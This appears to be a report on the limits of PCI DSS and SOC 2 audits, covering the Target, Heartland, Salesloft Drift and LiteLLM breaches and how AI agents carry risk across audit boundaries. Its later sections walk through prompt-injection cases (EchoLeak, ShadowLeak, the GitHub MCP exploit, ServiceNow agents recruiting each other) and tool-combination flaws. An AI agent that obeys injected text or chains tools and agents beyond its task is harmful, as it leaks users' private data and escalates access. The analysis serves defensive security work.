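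Target and Heartland were not isolated cases. In January 2015, *Breach Findings for Large Merchants* (Jones and Chan, 2015) presented Visa's review of breaches at large US merchants over the previous two years. One finding was "Completed PCI DSS validation before incident", meaning that merchants had completed the yearly demonstration of compliance before they were breached. Other findings included malware on tills, weak segmentation between the card environment and the core corporate network, misuse of administrators' accounts, inadequate monitoring and a weak audit function. The presentation does not give the total number of breaches, so it shows that these problems recurred but not what share of merchants had them.

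It does explain how the segmentation failed. Some merchants had flat networks, and others relied on VLANs and access lists, which Jones and Chan considered insufficient. In some cases the servers that distribute software patches could reach everything. This is a serious weakness because a thief who controls such a server can use it to install malware on every till, which Sierra and colleagues describe as a step in a typical attack. Yet in July 2015 the same Visa webinar graded VLANs with access lists and basic firewall rules as "good", the lowest of its three grades. An assessor could therefore have found support at Visa for either accepting or rejecting a merchant's VLANs.

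In October 2015 Visa published a fuller version of the findings, *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), based on US forensic reports. Most of the large merchants had completed validation before the breach, but the "environment did not reflect what was assessed". Merchants may have changed their networks after the assessor left, in which case more frequent checks would help. Or the assessor may have misunderstood the network, in which case a yearly check done the same way would only repeat the mistake. Visa doesn't say how many cases were of each kind.

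None of this shows that validation is useless, because card companies require large merchants to validate, and most of those that were never breached have probably done it too. None of the small merchants in the October findings had completed validation before the breach, but whether this is evidence for validation depends on how many small merchants had validated at all. To measure the effect, Visa would have to compare breach rates among merchants of similar size with and without validation, and these presentations don't include that comparison.

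### The reply that no breached firm was compliant

The card industry has long answered cases like these by saying that no breached firm had been found compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. Ellen Richey of Visa (2009) said so at a security conference two months after Heartland disclosed its losses, and Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) made much the same claim eight years later.

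According to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary*, passing a PCI DSS assessment means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment, which typically lasts a week or two. A firm can have its network properly segmented that week and undo the segmentation with its next network change. Verizon's testers at Target found default passwords and missing security patches, neither of which PCI DSS allows on systems in scope.

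The reply fits Heartland less well. Visa and MasterCard maintained that something had changed in the two weeks between the assessment and the start of the theft, and temporarily removed Heartland from their lists of compliant providers. Bob Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, told Kaplan that he had seen evidence of Heartland's non-compliance but none of any failing by the assessor. The flaw in the web form, however, was already years old at the time of the assessment, so a change in early May can't explain how the thieves got in, though it might explain how they crossed to the processing network. Visa (2013) lists SQL injection under Requirement 6 of the standard, which covers secure software. Heartland was therefore already non-compliant when Trustwave passed it, unless the web form was out of scope, in which case Trustwave had no duty to test it for SQL injection.

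Rich Mogull, a security consultant, complained to Kaplan that investigators arrive after a breach and "they always find something wrong". That is to be expected, since PCI DSS had more than 200 detailed requirements at the time. If a firm has a 99% chance of meeting each of 200 requirements on a given day, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. An investigator who checked everything would find a failure at about 87% of such firms, whether or not they had been breached. Real failures tend to come in groups, so the true figure would be different, but a single failure is weak evidence about why a breach happened.

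In 2016, 55.4% of the organizations Verizon reported on were fully compliant at an interim assessment. If compliance didn't affect the risk of a breach, about half of breached firms should also have been compliant, but the industry says none were. This would be strong evidence for the standard if both groups had been inspected in the same way. But an investigator at a breached firm already knows that something failed and can follow the thieves' route to find it, a search that took six weeks at Heartland.

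The claim is close to true by definition for breaches that begin outside the scope, so no such breach could count against it. PCI DSS lets a firm exclude a system only if a thief who controlled it could not endanger the card data. If a thief gets from an excluded system to the card data, the segmentation was inadequate and the firm was wrong to exclude the system. In February 2009 a writer at databreaches.net asked the Council whether a firm could ever be compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By late March the writer had received only an automatic acknowledgment, according to *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009).

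The *Star Tribune* reported that Target expected to be found non-compliant despite its September 2013 certificate, because investigators almost always reach that conclusion about breached firms. Such a finding may settle who pays, but a bank or customer who relied on the certificate that October could not have known about it.

The claim also turns attention away from the assessors. Trustwave had passed at least six other companies that were later breached, including Heartland, although it had carried out thousands of audits and most were not followed by any known problem. A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he had done about one assessment a week and that bonuses rose with the number completed. Russo said no forensic investigation had ever pointed to negligence by an assessor. Even careful assessors work within limits. Jennifer Fischer of Visa told Kaplan that an assessment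 might not exhaustively review every system in a merchant's network, and the analyst Julie Conroy thought a comprehensive audit of a company like Target would take too much time and money.

### What the standard changed

Version 3.0 of PCI DSS came out in November 2013, too late for Target's assessment, and merchants had to use it from January 2015. In their January presentation, Jones and Chan list a new requirement, 11.3.4, which says that a firm that separates its card environment from its core network must have penetration testers try to get across, to check that the separation works. Before this, a firm could present a network diagram and firewall settings as evidence.

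In the current version, 4.0.1, this rule is requirement 11.4.5. A firm that uses segmentation must test it at least once every 12 months and after any change to it. The tests must cover every segmentation method in use, and the tester must be organizationally independent but can be an employee. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers, which include processors such as Heartland.

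Under Requirement 12.5.2, the firm must document and confirm what is in scope at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. It must trace the flows of card data, look for card data outside the currently defined card environment, and identify every system that connects to that environment or could affect its security. It must also justify each exclusion. Requirement 12.5.2.1 has service providers do this every six months. The firm does this work itself, and the assessor must still check the scope separately. This way of finding what is in scope would also suit AI agents.

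A segmentation test would very probably have exposed Target's problem, given how easily Verizon's consultants reached the tills. It is less certain that a test would have exposed Heartland's. Its attackers needed about five months to cross from one network to the other, and testers with a week or two might have found no way through and reported that the segmentation worked.

The yearly scope review might have helped Target less than the test would have. The review requires a firm to identify third parties' connections to the card environment, but Fazio's login was for a billing system. An employee listing these connections could reasonably have left Fazio out, unless a test had already shown that the tills could be reached from the billing system.

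## SOC 2 audits and breaches through suppliers and integrations

After the Target and Heartland thefts, court papers and Senate hearings let outsiders compare the thieves' route with what the assessor had examined. That comparison is harder with SOC 2 because firms share the reports only with certain readers. Discourse's 2026 report, for instance, opens with a notice against unauthorized use, copying or distribution. The public may therefore learn exactly how thieves got into an audited firm without learning whether the auditor had examined the component that failed.

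### Four places for a failed component

A component can relate to a SOC 2 report in one of four ways. If the component fails, what would have helped depends on which of the four applies.

| Where the component stands | Example | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out of the description | The shop's memory store, which is missing from its first scope | A wider scope |
| Carved out as a supplier | The model provider, if the shop names it in its description | A careful reading of the supplier's own report |
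| Assigned to the customer | The shop's access token for the carrier's connector, which the carrier's report assumes the shop protects | Action by the customer |
| In scope | The refund interface | A better examination, or a more recent one |

A failure in a component the audit covered doesn't prove that the auditor was careless, since a control can work throughout the audit period and fail a month later. But if the auditor did examine the component badly, a wider scope would only have meant that more components were examined badly.

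Classifying a real breach with certainty requires the system description, the list of suppliers and the list of user-side controls. Investigators have documented the attackers' routes fairly well in the Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM breaches, but most of what follows about audit scope is inference.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that Salesloft, a sales software company, acquired in 2024. The Record explained that companies typically connect Drift to other systems to track their dealings with customers, including Salesforce, where they store customer records. To connect the two, a company gives Drift an access token for its Salesforce account. Drift held tokens for many companies, so a thief who stole them could enter those companies' Salesforce accounts without a password.

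The thieves started with Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the thieves downloaded code from the account, added a guest user and set up workflows, jobs that GitHub runs automatically. During the same months they looked around the systems that run Salesloft's and Drift's products, but The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that they went beyond limited reconnaissance there. They then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain how they had entered the GitHub account.

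Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thieves first counted the records of each kind, such as accounts, users and support cases, and then copied them. In one query they requested up to 10,000 support cases. They seem to have mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

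On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google published a warning on 26 August and widened it two days later, advising Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News. The true number was probably much higher, because that count leaves out companies that were still checking or preferred not to say.

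These accounts do not show what the auditors of Salesloft or its customers had examined. Under SOC 2's rules, the treatment of Drift's store of tokens would depend on whether the report was Salesloft's or a customer's.

| Whose report | Where Drift's store of tokens would stand |
| --- | --- |
| Salesloft's | In scope if management's description covered Drift, left out if it covered only Salesloft's other products |
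| A company that used Drift | Carved out if management named Salesloft as a supplier whose controls it needed, left out otherwise |
| Salesforce's | Assigned to the customer, who decides which outside programs to connect |

All of these reports could have been accurate on the day of the theft. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, and the thieves got in with valid tokens. A company that used Drift might have had excellent controls over its staff's logins, but the thieves didn't need those logins.

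Many of those companies would probably have left Drift out, because a sales chatbot doesn't look like a supplier whose controls matter to a company's promises. A software company could lose its chatbot for a week and still keep every promise about its service. But the chatbot's token gave access to support cases, where the company's customers may have pasted passwords. To spot that risk, management would have had to ask what the token could access, as well as what the chatbot was for.

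If Salesloft's description did cover Drift and the GitHub account, a quarterly access review like METR's might have caught the thieves early. They were in the GitHub account for up to four months, long enough for at least one review, and a reviewer checking the user list should have questioned the guest user.

ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that Salesloft later asked Mandiant to verify the segmentation between the Drift and Salesloft environments. PCI DSS would have required regular tests of that segmentation, but a firm's SOC 2 controls may not include any.

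Drift's customers could have reduced the damage themselves. Larsen and colleagues advise them to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys, replace any they find, and make sessions expire sooner. A company that had already removed keys from its support cases would still have lost its customers' details, but the thieves could not have used those cases to break into its cloud account.

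### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models and tracks their spending. Developers can install it from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. TechInformed reports 3,477,808 downloads on a single day at the end of March 2026. If the shop used a gateway like this, the gateway would sit between the agent application and the hosted model. The shop's list of twelve components has no row for a gateway, and management might think of it as part of the agent application.

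The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, says somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the chain of programs that tests, builds and publishes each new version.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses that let the malicious scanner do harm. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to one version that LiteLLM had already checked. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so a scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers stole these credentials and used them to publish their own releases.

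The first malicious LiteLLM release, version 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from any computer that ran it, and sent them to an address that did not belong to the company. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran every time Python started. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, which says it first reported the problem to PyPI, said the malware was discovered because a bug in it caused a crash.

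The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. An AI system generated that summary, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Users who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM did not receive the malware. Users were at risk if, during those hours, they requested the newest version or installed another program that requested it. LiteLLM had likewise failed to pin its version of Trivy. The company's hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, was not affected, nor was the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway that used pinned versions.

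Pinning was therefore, in practice, a user-side control for users who installed the package themselves. It is unknown whether LiteLLM's SOC 2 report listed it as one.

At the time, LiteLLM described itself on its website as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". (ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security.) The scope behind this claim is also unknown, and what we can conclude about the audit from the breach depends heavily on it.

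If management had described only the hosted service, the SOC 2 report could have been entirely accurate, since the malicious releases did not affect LiteLLM Cloud. A SOC 2 examination covers a particular service, and people who install a free package on their own computers may not be using that service. In that case, a developer who saw the SOC 2 claim and installed the package would have relied on a report that did not cover it.

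If the description had included the release pipeline, as METR's does, an auditor could have found all three weaknesses by reading configuration files, without predicting an attack on Trivy. But if management had listed no control on pinning, the auditor would have had to notice the gap and argue that the remaining controls did not address the risk.

Trivy doesn't fit well into SOC 2's treatment of suppliers. LiteLLM ran Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner, on its own pipeline, so management probably wouldn't have named Aqua as a supplier to carve out. SOC 2 has a criterion on managing vendors, CC 9.2, and TechInformed notes that the AICPA has pointed auditors to it for reporting breakdowns in vendor management. That criterion would have helped only if LiteLLM had listed the scanner's maker as a vendor.

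### Delve and the independence of LiteLLM's auditors

Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that LiteLLM obtained both its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve, a company that sells audit preparation software. When the malicious releases appeared, *Delve*, by an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, had already accused the company of producing identical reports for all its clients and effectively doing the auditor's job itself.

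According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. Nobody can know whether controls worked throughout a period until it ends. DeepDelver also alleged that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

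Delve denied this on 20 March, four days before the LiteLLM compromise. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports. It said that its software gathers information about a customer and gives auditors a dashboard for reviewing the evidence, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final reports. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network, according to the company. Delve described its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to revise, and said that reports look alike because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

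Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the allegations are unproven. Delve's reply is correct about how SOC 2 is supposed to work, since only a licensed accountant can give the opinion. But the main accusation is that auditors signed conclusions they had not reached themselves. The auditors' working papers could settle this where their signatures can't, because the papers would contain the samples, test dates and exceptions.

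In its statement, Delve acknowledged that it provides a draft report for customers to edit, but did not specify which parts of the report the draft includes. This could be harmless if the draft contained only the system description, but it would be a serious problem if the draft already contained the auditor's test results.

On 24 March Delve offered its customers free re-audits, free penetration tests and formal engagement letters from their auditors. A re-audit is useful to a customer who doubts the first audit, but it may not reassure one who doubts Delve if Delve introduces the auditor. LiteLLM chose to leave Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek both credentials again with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. DigitalToday reported that LiteLLM would pick the auditor itself. This probably mattered more than the change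 of software, because an auditor who depends on a platform for referrals has a reason to keep the platform happy.

Even an excellent auditor would have missed the weaknesses in the pipeline if they had examined only the hosted service. The accusations against Delve, even if all true, therefore would not show that bad auditing let the malware through.

### LiteLLM's second compromise, October 2026

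On 8 September 2026, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had completed the new examination. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release pipeline published another malicious version, 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally put in a public repository in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the key opened an internal tool that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file, but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub.

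Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages. Requiring a second person to approve each release gives little protection if one attacker holds both people's tokens.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

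After March, LiteLLM improved its security by separating the pipeline's steps into different environments. It also began signing its releases so that users could check that they came from the company. Signing protects users from an attacker who has stolen only the PyPI password. But in October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so users could not tell from the signature that anything was wrong.

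It is unknown whether the September report covered the release pipeline or the agent tool. The report came only about five months after the recertification was announced, and Type 2 periods usually last at least six months, so the period either began before the March compromise or was unusually short. If it ran from June to August, the audit would not have covered controls in May, when LiteLLM published the key. But the key still worked all summer, and an auditor checking how the company handled exposed secrets could have asked for proof that it had revoked them.

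A customer can find the audit period in the SOC 2 report, which LiteLLM offers through its online trust center. The customer should also check whether LiteLLM has ISO 27001 certification. LiteLLM's plan in March included both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, but its *Data Privacy and Security* page now lists only SOC 2 Type II under audits and certifications.

Management could easily leave the agent tool out of a system description, because LiteLLM's customers did not use it and it was not part of the gateway. But the tool held a token that could be used to change the code every customer received.

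### Telling a narrow scope from a poor audit

In 2026 the AICPA publicly expressed concern about the quality of SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, describes dozens of software vendors that promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Some refer customers to networks of accounting firms, often small, that may sign many reports with few staff. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a source are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

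O'Brien and the other accountants in the article work for firms that compete with these cheaper services, so they have a commercial reason to complain. They also acknowledge that the vendors' tools save auditors from collecting dozens of screenshots by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems, and that there is nothing wrong with doing a good examination quickly.

The AICPA went further in May with instructions for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. In the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Tim Kindem, the AICPA's technical director for peer review, explains that some firms do not tailor their SOC 2 examinations to each client, so their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients. Such an examination is "nonconforming", meaning it departs materially from professional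 standards.

A reviewer who reads only one report may miss this, because a template can look sensible by itself. When there are warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, Kindem suggests that reviewers select about five engagements from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. A firm that fails may have to change its quality system or pay for outside reviews of its completed work.

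These instructions also help to judge Delve's defense of templates. Two small software companies may sensibly adopt the same rule that a departing employee loses access within three days. But if one company had only four departures in the year and the other had ninety, two reports that each describe a sample of five can't both be right. Identical samples and tests are therefore much stronger evidence of bad auditing than similar lists of controls, which are weak evidence.

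Peer review does little about narrow scope. If the shop's auditor examined the four listed components carefully, a reviewer would have no reason to call the work nonconforming. The opposite also happens, when a description includes all twelve components but the auditor does little more than ask management whether the controls work.

A customer with access to the report can look for narrow scope by comparing the description with the product they use, and for poor auditing by reading the tests. The February article recommends asking whether the controls match the industry's risks and whether the tests suit the controls, and it warns against reports that rely too much on the client's word. A report on an AI gateway should explain how the gateway's maker controls new releases, since one bad release can reach every user. If the report has no such control, the customer should ask whether the release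 pipeline was out of scope or the auditor accepted a standard list of controls.

Even with a wide scope and a good auditor, a SOC 2 audit is also poorly suited to finding some faults. After March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its gateway's code, and independent researchers also sent in reports. By early April the company had fixed several vulnerabilities, including a critical one that let people bypass the login when a particular optional feature was on. A SOC 2 auditor might check that a company has its code reviewed and fixes what the reviewers find, but would not normally search the code for vulnerabilities.

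### Whether certified firms have fewer breaches

These cases, like Visa's breach findings, can't show whether audits reduce breaches, because they leave out the firms that weren't breached. Delve alone reported more than 1,700 customers.

HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, publishes a breach rate for the environments it has certified and reports that breaches there are rare. This is better evidence than a firm's own assurance. A low rate is also what we would expect if certification worked, since a firm that must show evidence for its controls has a reason to fix the weak ones before the assessment. But a certified environment is usually only part of a company, so the rate depends on which breaches HITRUST counts.

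In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, each firm has one certified environment. In a year, attackers break into 5 of those environments and into other systems at 45 more of the firms. The breach rate is 0.5% for certified environments and 5% for firms that hold a certificate. A hospital checking the safety of a supplier's certified billing system needs the lower figure if its data stays in that system. If the supplier also copies the data into a sales tool or a support mailbox, the hospital needs the higher figure.

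The Drift theft would be hard to classify in such a count. If a company's certified environment covered its main product but not its Salesforce account, the thieves would have taken its customers' details without entering that environment, and a count limited to it would record no breach. If the certified environment included the Salesforce account, the company might still argue that the break-in had happened at Salesloft. A scheme that publishes a breach rate would need a rule for breaches that begin at a supplier.

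The count also includes only breaches that somebody has discovered and reported. As with Visa's merchants, a fair test would need a comparison with similar uncertified firms, since firms that seek a demanding certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Publishing one breach rate for the certified environments and another for everything else at the same firms would also help. A low rate inside and a much higher one outside would be fairly good evidence that the certified environments are safer, though firms may choose to certify systems that were easier to protect. Customers could also see how much risk remains in the parts that the certificate leaves out.

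## How an agent carries risk across the audit boundary

An agent routinely moves between systems such as a sales chatbot and companies' customer records, whereas the Drift thieves had to steal tokens to get from one to the other. The shop's support agent reads a stranger's email, opens a customer's record and pays out money. Five of the nine components it used for the lost parcel are outside the shop's audit scope.

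Risk can cross the audit boundary by at least five routes. An outsider's text can steer the agent, a token can give it more authority than its task needs, tools that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination, a tool can be added or changed after the audit, and the agent can hand work to another agent. In each case, an auditor who tests components one at a time may find that they all work. A thorough auditor would also follow data from one component to the next, as PCI DSS requires for card data, but a scope written as a list of components doesn't require this.

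### Text from outside that steers the agent

Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the outsider's text in the same input and can't reliably tell them apart.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looked like an ordinary business request and did nothing when it arrived. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service passed the request, including the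 data, to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Part of the difference comes from a boundary question in the scoring system, which is whether a flaw in one component can harm things outside that component's control. Microsoft answered yes and the database's staff answered no.

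Microsoft had one filter for manipulative emails and another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. The attack got past both, so an auditor who tested either one hard might have found a weakness. But much of the chain worked as Microsoft had designed it. The mail system delivered a message that contained no malware, Copilot found a message relevant to the question, and the employee's program loaded an image from an approved Microsoft address. The harm began when Copilot treated a sentence in the email as an instruction, and an auditor checking the mail system or the document store would have had no reason to test for that. Microsoft ran all of these components, so no carved-out supplier was to blame. Only the email came from outside, and an audit scope can list an inbox reader but not the emails that strangers will send.

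*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email again made the agent send inbox data to an outsider, but this time from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own browsers and computers might not have detected the leak. If an audit report listed that monitoring as a user-side control, the customer could operate it perfectly and still miss the leak.

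The shop's agent takes in outside text through the inbox reader, web search and the carrier's answers. The first scope covers none of these, and adding only the inbox reader would leave web search and the carrier's answers unexamined.

### A token with more authority than the task needs

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI programs to other software. GitHub publishes an MCP connector for its own service. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an outsider could use that connector to reach private code.

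The user in the demonstration had a public repository, where anyone could report a bug, and several private ones. The researchers filed a bug report containing instructions for the agent, and the user then asked the agent to look at the open reports. The agent read the planted report, opened the private repositories and published information from them in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America. The program requires approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users approve everything in advance.

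GitHub's connector had no bug. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it could reach the private repositories because it uses the user's own account. An access review like METR's would have found a valid token belonging to someone entitled to see every repository. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask what access the task needed. Reading the bug reports in one public repository requires no access to private ones.

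That question is hard to answer by looking at a token, because the same token serves many tasks. The shop's agent needs a database token that opens any customer's record, since any customer might write in, but each email usually calls for only one record. The shop can't issue a narrower token in advance, so its application would have to narrow the access for each email. Invariant Labs, which sells software for the purpose, proposes a similar rule for GitHub that limits an agent to one repository per session.

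### Tools that are harmless alone

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported flaws in Anthropic's connector for Git, a program that developers use to track versions of their code. One function could create a Git repository in any folder the connector could access, without checking the folder's location. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) rates this flaw as medium severity. But if the user had also switched on a connector that could write files, an attacker could run programs on the user's computer by getting the agent to read text the attacker had written.

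The timeline in Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* suggests that such a flaw is easy to underrate when looking at one tool. The security firm's first report, in June 2025, covered only the Git connector, and a day later it was classed as "informative" and not accepted. In July the firm reported what the two connectors could do together, and Anthropic reopened the case, accepted it in September and finished the fixes in December. Anthropic may have had another reason to reopen the case, because the July report also described a way to overwrite files with the Git connector alone. Cyata now advises firms to check which connectors they run together.

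Some combinations are easy to recognize. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data even if every tool works properly. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, finds the same combination in Copilot. The shop's agent has it too, through its customer database, inbox reader and email sender. It needs all three tools to answer customers' emails about their orders, so the shop can't solve the problem by removing one.

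The number of checks grows quickly for less obvious combinations. The agent application can call eight of the shop's twelve components: the customer database, refund interface, inbox reader, email sender, web search, carrier's connector, memory store and bookkeeping vendor's agent.

| Tools checked together | Calculation | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 8 | 8 |
| Pairs | (8 × 7) ÷ 2 | 28 |
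| Triples | (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ 6 | 56 |
| Every group of two or more | 2⁸ − 8 − 1 | 247 |

Auditing each tool alone covers eight checks and leaves out the other 247. The shop's first scope does worse because it includes only two of the eight tools, the database and the refund interface, and so contains only one pair and no triples. Adding a ninth tool would give an auditor who works tool by tool one more check, but it would also create eight new pairs and 28 new triples.

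Most of these 247 groups are probably harmless, and no sensible auditor would test them all. An auditor could instead sort the tools by what they can do, for example with Willison's three abilities, and test the groups that have all three. But the auditor would first need to know about all eight tools.

### A tool that changes after approval

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A team's shared project can contain a file that tells Cursor which tools to start, and Cursor used to ask each user once whether to trust it. According to Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor never checked an approved tool again, even if somebody changed its commands. A person with access to the project could therefore get a harmless tool approved and replace it later. Check Point Research reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025 and warned that the replacement would run every time a user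 opened the project. Cursor's advisory, which The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes, confirms that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a user's machine.

An auditor who asked for evidence of approval would have received a genuine record that correctly described the tool when it was approved. A list of tool names would not have revealed the change either, since the name could stay the same. The shop has this problem with the carrier's connector, which the carrier can rewrite at any time.

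Agents can also acquire tools without an attacker's involvement. Some systems now update an agent's memory, instructions and tools from its own experience, so by December an agent may have abilities that nobody had seen when it was audited in June. Even if a firm tested every update before accepting it, the updates could conflict with each other, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in an experiment described below.

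### Work handed to another agent

ServiceNow's Now Assist lets companies run several agents that can find each other and share work. In an experiment by the security firm AppOmni, a user with few permissions wrote a support ticket containing instructions to copy the contents of another ticket, which the user was not allowed to read. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the new ticket. That agent could read and summarize tickets but not change them, so it recruited a second agent that could update records. The second agent copied the confidential text to where the first user could see it. In other tests, the agents gave a user an administrator's role and emailed records to outsiders.

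The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. It succeeded because the agents acted with the administrator's permissions and because, by default, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same channel on the same team and made them discoverable to one another.

An auditor examining the first agent would have found that it couldn't alter records, and might reasonably have called it low-risk. The second agent altered only records that the administrator was entitled to alter. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask which agents could call which others, and whose permissions those calls used. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve powerful actions.

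At the shop, the support agent passes refunds to the bookkeeping vendor's agent. If the shop includes the customer's explanation with each refund, text written by a stranger can reach an agent that belongs to another company and that the shop's auditor has never seen.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Researchers have recently tried to prove or measure how far checks on individual parts can vouch for a whole system. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the simplest proof. Let *A* be a set of abilities, and let cl(*A*) be everything a system can do by using them, alone or together. The set is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing forbidden. Now suppose that ability *u* and ability *v* together make a forbidden result *f* possible, and that neither does so alone. Then:

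- cl({*u*}) = {*u*}, which is safe
- cl({*v*}) = {*v*}, which is safe
- cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}, which is unsafe

For the shop, *u* could be reading customers' addresses, *v* sending email to strangers, and *f* sending a customer's address to a stranger. Spera admits that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proof doesn't establish how often they occur. In 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once, though most of those steps were presumably useful rather than harmful.

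In Spera's model, every part of a safe set is also safe. This could save auditors work, because if an auditor showed that all eight tools were safe together, the shop could remove any of them without a new check. This doesn't always hold for real agents, because some components reduce risk. If the shop removed a filter on its inbox, for example, the agent would become riskier.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a result that applies directly to certificates for single agents. In a simplified version with two senders and two receivers, no list of individually approved agents can allow every safe pair without also allowing a dangerous one. The senders are numbered 1 and 2, and so are the receivers. A sender passes its number to its partner and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if that number matches its own, and otherwise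 stops. All four agents are harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four agents. That list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

The proof does not rule out certifying agents one at a time in a way that guarantees safety in combination, but the certifier would need a stricter list that refuses some agents that are harmless on their own. For example, if a certifier approved only senders, every pair on the list would be safe, but some harmless pairs would be rejected.

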